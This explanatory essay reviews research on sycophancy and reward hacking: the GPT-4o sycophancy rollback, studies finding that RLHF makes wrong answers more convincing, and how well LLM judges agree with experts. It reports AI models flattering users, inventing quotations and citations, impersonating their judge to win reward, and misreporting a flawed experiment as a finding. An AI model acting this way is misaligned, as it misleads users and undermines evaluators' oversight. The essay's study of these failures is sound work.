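The expert testers had not identified the problem, so the episode does not simply show that experts were right and users were wrong. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It also had no launch test for sycophancy to measure a concern that was still vague. The testers were experienced model designers who knew OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, not psychologists judging how a reply would affect a distressed person.

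We also can't tell how reliable such hunches usually are, because OpenAI does not say how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If that happens with most updates, their concern in April was weak evidence at the time, even if it looks good in hindsight.

Ordinary users helped to expose the fault after launch. OpenAI watched early usage and internal signals, including users' feedback, for two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. So users' reactions were useful once the company had many more of them and was no longer reducing them to an average rating. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

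### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process, and said it would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. It now promised to explain even small updates and their known limitations.

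The new tests should make it harder for the same fault to get through again. They offer less protection against faults that nobody has identified yet. To catch those, OpenAI still depends on testers who notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is. Its account includes no rule for how strong such a tester's objection must be to stop an update that users like.

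## Does training on human approval make wrong answers more convincing?

Once enough people were using the April GPT-4o update, it was plain that the model flattered them. Training on human approval could also make a model's mistakes look more like correct answers, which would be much harder to notice. Raters already accept some wrong answers from models not trained to please them. If training raises the share of wrong answers they accept (the false positive rate), their approval becomes a worse measure of quality the more a developer trains on it.

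Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, explain this hypothesis using three quantities. Correctness is what the developer wants, such as a program that works. Approval is the judgment of a person with limited time. The training reward is an automatic substitute for approval, usually a reward model's score. Training raises the reward directly, and correctness and approval rise only to the extent that they correlate with it.

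Sometimes a model earns a high reward for output that no person would approve, such as a barely readable summary that suits a scoring formula. This does limited harm, because people see the problem and reject the output. Wrong output that earns both a high reward and human approval is more dangerous, and it can occur because a reward model learns its raters' mistakes.

### Pushing too hard on a reward model

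The gap between a reward model and the raters it imitates is the better understood part of the problem. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against these smaller models.

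They tried reinforcement learning and a simpler method called best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward score. Both gave the same pattern. The small reward model's score kept climbing, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. For best-of-n, the true gain fitted the formula

R = d(a − b·d).

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would usually write. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant a is the initial rate of improvement, and b reflects how quickly the reward model becomes unreliable. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, d = a/b. For best-of-n, d² equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. If the gain peaked at the best of 10 answers, it would be zero at the best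 of about 740, although the reward model's score would still be rising.

Gao and colleagues offer two main explanations. The first is noise. If a reward model's errors vary as much as the true quality of the answers does, only half of any gain in its score is real. This kind of noise shrinks the gain but cannot make the true score fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the second explanation, which is that the reward model is scoring answers unlike any in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the original model. In their experiments it only had the effect of stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

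More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the raters, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest true gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to 10,000 comparisons brings half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. The curve still fitted well after they added random errors that flipped about a third of the labels.

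Random errors can cancel out, but errors that most raters share do not, as the earlier calculation with misleading pairs showed. Both studies treat the labelling model's verdict as correct by definition. Gao and colleagues named this assumption as their main limitation, since real labellers sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they want. Testing for that kind of error requires real people and questions with known answers.

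### Wen and colleagues' experiment

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. The first, QuALITY, is a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, and its answer key comes from readers who had no time limit. The researchers kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The second task, APPS, consists of programming problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each, and a program had to pass all of them to count as correct.

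They tried two reward models on the reading task. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, the other on 38,716 comparisons by Arena's voters. For programming they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they imitated how people check code. In a pilot study, programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so a program earned the reward if it passed the problem's two easiest tests. This rule agreed with the programmers' verdicts almost as well as the programmers agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). The language models were Llama 2 for reading and a DeepSeek model for programming, each with 7 billion parameters.

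For the reading task, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes per answer with the passage on screen. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each program and the option to run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, and a training round had already removed careless applicants. They judged answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had written each answer.

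Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, but approval did:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on QuALITY verdicts | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
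| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, about 100 per setup. Each rate could be off by about 10 points, but the increases of 18 to 24 points are too large to attribute to chance. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the setup, so the result does not come from a few gullible people. The evaluators did not try less hard either, since the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests.

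The readers' results look worse than the programmers' partly because the readers' task was nearly impossible. They had three minutes for a 5,000-token passage that takes about fifteen minutes to read. They did only slightly better than chance before RLHF, and worse than chance after RLHF with the first reward model. The programmers had relevant training and more realistic conditions, but their false positive rate still rose by 18 points.

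After RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were more coherent. Before, they sometimes switched from supporting one option to supporting the other, which evaluators spotted. Afterwards they supported the same option throughout, with better-looking evidence, some of it invented. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. Programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The corresponding program from before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the first test the evaluator wrote.

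As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained the models with correctness as the reward. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the approval-based reward was the cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. They also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had caught deliberately planted flaws in another model almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on their models.

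### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) set out to build on this experiment and ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The article appeared in the blog track of ICLR, the machine learning conference that had accepted the original paper a year earlier. The three researchers ran the original code for the reading task with the reward model trained on Arena votes. As in the original paper, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

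Chandna and colleagues traced this to two faults in the code. Neither reward model received the story that the question was about. Each scored an argument using only the question, the two options and the argument itself, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check it. The language model did receive the story, but the code cut it off after roughly 480 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them.

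A model in that position can learn to argue better for a guess but not to be right more often, which matches the original experiment's results. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward models' inputs, and the story is not among them, but a reader could easily miss this. Chandna and colleagues found no mention of the shortened stories in the paper.

They then gave both models the full story, which required Llama 3.1 because it can take in far longer texts than Llama 2. They also had the model reason before it answered instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to about 50%.

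This is strong evidence that the original setup exaggerated the problem, but it does not settle the question. Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three setups, partly because each run needed eight high-end GPUs for about three days, and they did not repeat the human study. They therefore measured whether the model became more accurate, but the hypothesis is also about how convincing its wrong answers are. A model can become more accurate and also more convincing when it is wrong. Suppose that the false positive rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2% after the fixes. Per 100 answers, people would have accepted about 24 of the 51 wrong ones before training and 20 of the 28 wrong ones afterwards. Users would be slightly better off overall, but anyone who received a wrong answer would be much less likely to notice.

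Their own extra test also complicates their conclusion. They kept the new model and the new prompts but removed the stories again, and accuracy stayed near 50%. Because accuracy no longer fell, they say that reward hacking (earning a high reward without doing what the developer wanted) disappeared. But Wen and colleagues mainly claimed that approval rises while correctness stays about the same, and accuracy that stays at the level of guessing is compatible with that. The test also shows that the missing stories alone did not cause the small fall in accuracy, since accuracy did not fall in this test even though the stories were missing.

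The original team answered that the flaws were deliberate, because they wanted to imitate flawed supervision and people with little time cannot check every answer against a long article. They added that many developers still shorten texts to save computing power. The first point has some merit, since Arena's voters also tend to judge answers without checking them against a source. Withholding the story from the language model itself is harder to defend, because the paper had presented its setup as standard practice. A developer might do that by accident but is unlikely to do it as a standard method.

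Chandna and colleagues criticise the programming experiment much less. It cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. They did not re-run it, but they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% is therefore the most credible of the three results, though it comes from ten evaluators and a reward that programs could earn by passing two easy tests.

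### Later experiments

A later Google DeepMind experiment avoided both faults of the reading task, though its judge was a model instead of people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style maths problems. They rewarded it according to the verdict of a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read the whole problem and solution. Training on the answer key instead brought accuracy to 77.3%, so the problems were solvable.

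Training on the judge's verdict raised accuracy to a peak of 72.6%, after which accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Gao and colleagues had found the same pattern with reward models. The judge's verdicts became less and less reliable at identifying correct solutions. The model had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that impersonated the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments.

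This is the clearest evidence that the effect does not depend on missing information. A person would probably see through a solution written as if by its own examiner, so the result applies more to model judges than to human ones. The model learned to exploit the judge faster under pairwise comparison, the usual format for human feedback, than when the judge assessed one solution at a time.

Kenton and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a critic, a second role for the same model, which earned reward by persuading the judge that a solution was wrong. Peak accuracy rose to 74.7% and stayed high as training continued. The critic needed a word limit, because without one it learned to write very long arguments, which the judge favoured, and won almost every time.

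Experiments with real people show a similar problem when models are optimized for persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to language models about political issues. They trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion, then generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the highest-scoring one. For the small Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average shift in opinion from about 6 to 9 points on a 100-point scale. Across the study, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

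Unlike ordinary chatbot training, Hackenburg and colleagues' training aimed to change minds. But its reward, like an ordinary reward model, had no term for accuracy, and adding one may help. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), a small model played a prosecutor who had to persuade a judge. Reinforcement learning often made it fabricate and misrepresent more. Penalties for such tactics suppressed many of them, and the model could still move the judge towards a conviction. This approach works for tactics a developer can name and detect, but invented evidence often takes a lot of work to detect.

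*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while vague qualifiers and empty rhetoric became more common, by about 10% and 6% on a test of political neutrality. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested open models on 900 questions about law, science and medicine, before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%.

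Invented citations are a good test case because they look as convincing as real ones to anyone who does not check them. Arena's voters apparently often don't check, since they rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as relevant ones. Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as how many there were. It preferred the trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because that output contained more citations. But fabrication did not rise most where it was most tempting, contrary to the prediction he made before the experiment. Trained models may just be following requests for sources they do not have. He concludes that the reward is a possible cause and that proving it would require changing the reward during training.

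### How much of the hypothesis stands

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in production, as with GPT-4o. But they distinguish users' ratings from those of paid annotators, who follow instructions and have less reason to reward flattery. They doubt that the 2024 experiment reveals much about how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

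That seems right for the reading task. For reward models and model judges, there is now solid evidence that enough training makes the score diverge from the truth, even when the judge has everything it needs. For people, the best evidence is the programming result, which nobody has yet repeated with the full problem descriptions. The reading results show only that a model that cannot find the right answer learns to defend a wrong one better. That situation is fairly common, since people often ask chatbots about things the model does not know.

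It is still unknown whether wrong answers also become more convincing when the model could have learned the right ones. Researchers could settle this without a large project by training a model with the full stories, as Chandna and colleagues did, and then showing people its wrong answers from before and after training. The original human study took 150 hours of evaluators' time in total.

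## Do model judges side with generalists or with experts?

Human studies like Wen and colleagues' are expensive, so many developers have a language model judge the outputs instead, and some also train on its verdicts. They then need to know whether those verdicts are closer to the opinions of ordinary users or of experts. A model judge that shares ordinary users' views on medical advice will repeat their mistakes, while one that agrees with doctors could do some of their routine checking.

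### How a model judge works

A model judge is usually an ordinary chatbot model given a prompt that contains the user's question, one or more answers, and instructions for assessing them. The judge may compare two answers, which is called pairwise comparison, or mark one answer against a rubric, a list of criteria such as whether a summary leaves out an allergy. The developer can also give the judge a persona ("You are an expert dietitian"), examples that people have already judged, or reference material such as clinical guidelines. Few developers retrain a model for the job. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 medical studies, of which 132 relied on prompt design and 10 fine-tuned the judge.

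Model judges have well-known biases, and may favour the answer they read first, the longer answer, or text from a related model. Developers can correct for reading order by shuffling the answers. A bias towards answers that non-experts prefer would be harder to notice, because people who share those preferences would see it as good judgment.

Model judges could plausibly side with generalists because most chatbots have gone through RLHF, mostly with non-specialist raters. A model may apply those raters' standards when prompted to choose the better of two answers. But models also learn from textbooks and professional guidelines during pre-training, which could give them knowledge that lay raters lack.

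Early evidence for model judges came from general conversation. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that strong judges agreed with people's preferences more than 80% of the time on such tasks. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) surveys this research and concludes that, on subjective questions, well-prompted judges agree with people at least as well as people agree with one another. For example, GPT-4 matched the consensus of raters on Chatbot Arena more often than individual raters did. Those raters were ordinary visitors, so the result shows that GPT-4 shared their taste but is no evidence about experts.

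### Dietitians, psychologists and GPT-4

In October 2024, Szymanski and colleagues compared a model judge with both experts and lay people. They wrote 25 prompts about nutrition and 25 about mental health, and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians, with almost ten years' experience on average, chose the better answer to each nutrition prompt. Ten clinical psychologists, averaging fifteen years, did the same for mental health. Ten lay people per field judged the same pairs. GPT-4 also judged them, once with a plain prompt and once with an instruction to act as an expert in the field.

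| Agreement on which answer was better | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 with an expert persona, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 with an expert persona, with lay people | 76% | 76% |
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

The 68% and 64% agreement with experts given in the paper's abstract are the figures with the persona. If the raters chose each model's answers equally often, guessing would produce 50% agreement. GPT-4's 64% agreement with the dietitians would then correspond to a kappa of 0.28, and its 80% agreement with lay people to 0.60.

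The raters also explained their choices. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such errors and omissions, and its explanations tended to repeat details from the answers. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts often wanted less detail. Another psychologist preferred a short answer because a reader with obsessive-compulsive disorder might find a long one worrying. GPT-4 and the experts both liked answers that sent people to a professional.

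Szymanski and colleagues also asked narrower questions. GPT-4 agreed with the psychologists 80% of the time about which answer was more accurate, and with the dietitians 56% of the time. The expert persona raised agreement with the dietitians on accuracy to 67%, but cut agreement with the psychologists on clarity from 70% to 40%. Each figure is based on only about ten questions, so they are all very rough.

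The main figures are also imprecise. GPT-4's overall agreement rates are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that each of the 25 prompts counted once. If so, the persona changed the result by one prompt in each comparison. Agreement on 16 of 25 prompts is compatible with a true rate between about 45% and 80%. Szymanski and colleagues report a highly significant difference between experts and lay people (p < 0.0001), but they probably treated each rater's verdict as independent evidence. Across both fields, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 31 of 50 prompts and with the lay people on 40. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in ten. So GPT-4 was probably closer to the lay people, but we cannot tell from the study how much closer, and the persona may have made no difference.

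Szymanski and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 inherited lay preferences from RLHF. Their results fit that explanation but do not test it. GPT-4 and the lay people may both have liked detail and missed clinical mistakes, regardless of what GPT-4's training rewarded. A direct test would compare one model's verdicts before and after preference training. GPT-4 is also an old model, so later studies are a better guide to current judges.

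### Which doctors does the judge agree with?

Model judges look much better in the medical studies that Li and colleagues reviewed. Thirteen of those studies reported how often a judge agreed with experts, with rates from 66% to 96% and a median of 83%.

Some of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. The 96% came from four models voting together on multiple-choice questions drawn from treatment guidelines. A judge that checked 13,290 separate statements from hospital summaries agreed with experts 89% of the time. On mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective, agreement was 73%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest agreement, 66%, but it had to sort links between medical terms into four categories, which is harder to get right by guessing than a yes-or-no question.

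Ten studies reported kappa, with a median of 0.78. That is strong agreement, but it did not always hold when the material changed. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, and only 0.24 after researchers altered the concepts.

A judge's agreement rate can depend even more on the reference it is compared with than on the material it judges. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* (Chen, Wen and Zulkernine, 2025) describes a system that summarises medical text and checks its own output. According to Li and colleagues, the judge in that study agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with a majority of them only 51% of the time.

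A judge that flips a coin could produce almost the same two numbers. Suppose that each verdict has two options and that the experts are unanimous on a third of the items. On the other two thirds, any verdict agrees with at least one expert. That judge would then agree with at least one expert on 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 83% of the items, and with the majority on 50%. The model judge may still have some skill, since 51% agreement with the majority would be well above chance if there were more than two options. But its 83% agreement with at least one expert is very weak evidence of skill.

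The median of 83% across the thirteen studies may also be too high, because researchers who find that their judge disagrees with doctors have less reason to use it or publish the comparison. Li and colleagues did not combine the studies into a single estimate because the tasks, judges and reference standards differed too much.

### Judging literature reviews

Many of the medical judges checked answers against set criteria. In *LitReview Arena*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked a judge a more open question, which of two literature reviews would be the better starting point for a researcher. They also recruited 105 people with experience writing AI papers and matched them to topics they knew. People wrote some of the reviews, and nine AI systems wrote the rest. In about 3,000 expert judgments, the human reviews ranked first on overall usefulness and on four narrower questions. The AI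 systems won 23% of decisive matches against them.

Zhao and colleagues then had Alibaba's Qwen3-235B judge 500 of the comparisons with a short prompt. For overall usefulness, it ranked GPT-5.2's reviews first and the human reviews eighth out of ten. The gap was so large that, by Arena's formula, the judge would almost never choose a human review over one of GPT-5.2's.

However, the judge ranked the nine AI systems in nearly the same order as the experts did, with only two adjacent pairs swapped. Most of the mismatch came from how the judge rated human writing, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it scored the fluent style of AI models as quality. A developer comparing two AI systems might never notice this fault, but someone asking whether AI has caught up with human reviewers would get the wrong answer.

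Zhao and colleagues also measured agreement on individual comparisons. To see whether two judges would agree, they added DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Question | Qwen with experts | Experts with one another | Qwen with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the literature | 59% | 83% | 78% |
| Support for claims | 55% | 56% | 75% |
| Structure | 60% | 64% | 75% |
| Research suggestions | 62% | 56% | 74% |
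| Overall usefulness | 61% | 86% | 75% |

They conclude that judges are weakest on questions that require synthesis, such as structure and research suggestions. The table does not support that very well. The experts often disagreed on those questions, and Qwen agreed with them about as often as they agreed with one another. Qwen fell far short of the experts' rate of agreement on coverage and overall usefulness, where they mostly agreed. The columns are not perfectly comparable, because Qwen received half credit whenever an expert declared a tie or rejected both reviews, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of 25 points.

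Stronger judges agreed more with the experts, and so did judges that saw examples of expert verdicts. For each comparison, Zhao and colleagues picked past comparisons with a similar topic or structure, and added research suggestions from human-written reviews. The next table gives the correlation between each judge's ranking and the experts' on overall usefulness.

| Judge | Short prompt | With expert examples |
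|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Qwen reached 0.63 with randomly chosen examples, so choosing relevant ones helped too. For Qwen with the short prompt, the two leaderboards that Zhao and colleagues publish correlate at 0.64 rather than 0.47, perhaps because the judge saw only a sample of the comparisons. Since human reviews caused most of Qwen's errors, the examples may have helped mainly by showing it that experts preferred those reviews. A judge that had learned only this would keep favouring human reviews even after AI systems wrote better ones.

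### Judges that agree with each other

Qwen and DeepSeek agreed with each other on about three quarters of the comparisons for each question. Qwen agreed with the experts less often than that on every question. Someone who saw only the two models' verdicts would have thought them fairly reliable.

Researchers use this kind of agreement as evidence of quality. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), a study of vague questions put to models that read images, compares four judges from OpenAI and Google. Their agreement was 0.867 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with more than two raters. Four people also rated how appropriate one judge's verdicts were, and these ratings correlated at 0.82. But people who see a verdict first may be inclined to go along with it, so asking them to score the answers without seeing it would have been a harder test.

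Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, measured how far agreement among judges can be trusted. They used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and daily life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored each answer. The table shows the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| What the raters scored | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
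|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met checkable requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

For the checkable requirements, model judges agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another. For the other two qualities, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% and 66% as strongly. The judges therefore shared something that the people did not.

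That does not show that the judges were wrong, because the three people were not subject experts. Generalist raters often miss false claims, so the judges may sometimes have been right about made-up content.

Averaging several judges helped, but only up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues held out one person at a time, then measured how well that person and the judges each correlated with the average of the other two people. On made-up content, the correlation was about 0.29 for a single judge, 0.41 for the average of all five judges, and 0.44 for the held-out person. On acceptable language, it was 0.38 for the five judges together and 0.43 for the person. Each extra judge added less than the one before, and they estimate that even an unlimited number of similar judges would stay slightly below one person on both qualities. Shared errors also limited Kohli's panel of nine judges, which was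 worth only about two independent votes.

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained three open models on people's ratings of health answers. The models then used more of the rating scale, but the correlation between their ratings and people's rose only from 0.08 to 0.13. This is weak evidence against the idea that a judge easily learns its raters' preferences, although RLHF normally uses much more data. Because the health ratings came from a single pool of 15 people, it is impossible to tell how well the raters agreed with one another, and so how high a judge could have scored.

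Consistency is no more reliable a sign of accuracy than agreement between judges. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small judges whose verdicts barely changed when researchers repeated the test, but correlated only weakly with those of a human panel. Disagreement between judges is more informative, because at least one of them must be wrong. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) had three models assess whether selected passages justified rulings of the European Court of Human Rights. The models sometimes disagreed about the same document, and their agreement with a legal expert was mostly no better than fair. With one expert and 30 documents, the study cannot measure agreement with experts precisely, but the disagreement between the models was reason enough to distrust them as judges.

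### A judge that did better than individual experts

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) report that a model judge agreed with experts more than the experts agreed with each other. Their system proposes unusual research ideas, and an automated pipeline runs experiments on each idea and writes a report. GPT-5.5 compared the reports. To check its verdicts, the researchers recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one of ten pairs of reports by the same criteria as the judge, with five people per pair.

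GPT-5.5 agreed with 68% of the individual verdicts, while two experts who judged the same pair agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

GPT-5.5's 68% agreement with the experts was not far below the highest rate possible. With five verdicts per pair and 58% agreement among the experts, a judge who always sided with the majority would have matched between 72% and 78% of the verdicts, depending on how the votes were split. GPT-5.5 could agree with the experts more often than they agreed with one another because each expert's verdict partly reflects personal quirks, which two experts seldom share.

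But ten pairs are very few. The margin of error on the 68% runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the experts' 58%. Random guessing would match the majority on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time. The experts had general training in the field, but Artiles and colleagues, unlike Zhao and colleagues, did not match them to the subject of each report. Experts with closer knowledge might have agreed more with one another and less with the judge. Two of the researchers also co-founded Tiptree, a company that develops research-discovery tools. The judge had ranked their system's reports highest, so they had an interest in finding it reliable.

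### What brings a judge closer to experts

Model judges do best when experts have already decided what to look for. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, judges with a detailed marking guide came close to the trained raters on a behaviour that lay people often missed. In *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026), three legal experts rated how well a small model had picked out the facts relevant to sentencing in 200 Chinese cases. Qwen3-32B, given the same instructions, agreed with the experts almost as closely as they agreed with one another. For the same reason, HealthBench, a test in which a model grades medical answers, uses criteria written by doctors.

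A model judge can have clear criteria and still lack the knowledge to apply them. GPT-4o did worse than Qwen on the sentencing cases, possibly because it had seen less Chinese legal text. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of AI-written appeal judgments, a model judge's scores correlated with those of four legal experts at 0.77 on the consistency of the verdict, 0.71 on legal reasoning, and only 0.45 on the consistency of the facts. The judge agreed less with the experts on facts than on legal reasoning, even though checking facts sounds like the better-defined task.

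Newer judges agree more closely with human raters. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) tests judges on suggestions for improving software design. GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.48 with the majority of human raters. GPT-5.5, which came out during the study, reached 0.59, or 82% of the experts' average kappa with one another (0.72).

That percentage is probably too generous, because the study compares the judge with a majority but each expert with another individual. A majority is easier to agree with, as the averaged scores were in Chi and colleagues' study. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, the judges' correlation with one person on the checkable requirements was 0.42, below the 0.47 between two people. Their correlation with the average of three people was 0.52, which would have made them seem better than a human rater.

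The remedy is to give the judge and the experts the same target. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a project that checks whether AI-written hospital discharge summaries contain the key facts, had seven physicians make the same judgments as its model judges. It scored each physician against the majority of the other six, then averaged the seven scores to estimate how well a single physician would do. The panel of model judges had to come within a preset margin of that average. This check requires several experts to mark the same items, but only for a sample, which in this project's benchmark was 30 patients.

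## Do today's gains survive when specialists grade professional work?

Model judges are cheap substitutes for an expert's opinion. Developers also use benchmarks and test suites, which a computer can mark against fixed answers for almost nothing. In 2023 such answer keys showed how little the ChatGPT copies had learned while crowd workers were praising them. But an answer key is ground truth only for what it checks, and most professional work has requirements that no key covers. A chart can plot the right numbers and still confuse its readers, and a program can pass its tests and still be hard to maintain. Some of the improvement suggested by the high scores of the strongest 2026 models could therefore be only apparent, and only people who do the job would notice.

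### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2026 it tested how well models could do its staff's work. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and roughly the context a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

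In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded AI models' work by hand against the criteria it applies to employees. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average. No piece of work scored 100%, the level at which Epoch could hand the task over, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it.

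Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), a second report published in November, again found that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. By then Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher when people graded the work.

| Model | Round | Benchmark index | Average by hand |
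|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about level with Fable 5.2 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |

The figure of 174 comes from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's gain on the index came with a large gain in real work, while OpenAI's gain of about five points came with none. OpenAI's would then be an apparent gain, at least on Epoch's work. OpenAI had advertised the new model, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, as "a new standard for professional work".

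Eleven tasks are too few to be sure of this. If the gap between two models typically varies by 25 points from one task to the next, the average over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a 17-point gap would be barely distinguishable from chance. Epoch's staff were also judging whether a machine could replace them, which might make anyone strict, and some of their criteria concern a house style that an outsider would not know. New employees also have first drafts sent back, so a model that falls short of 100% may still do as well as a person would on a first attempt.

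### Where the models failed

The mistakes Epoch describes are more informative than the averages. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The result looked clear in the write-up, so a reader would have had to check the set-up to find the fault.

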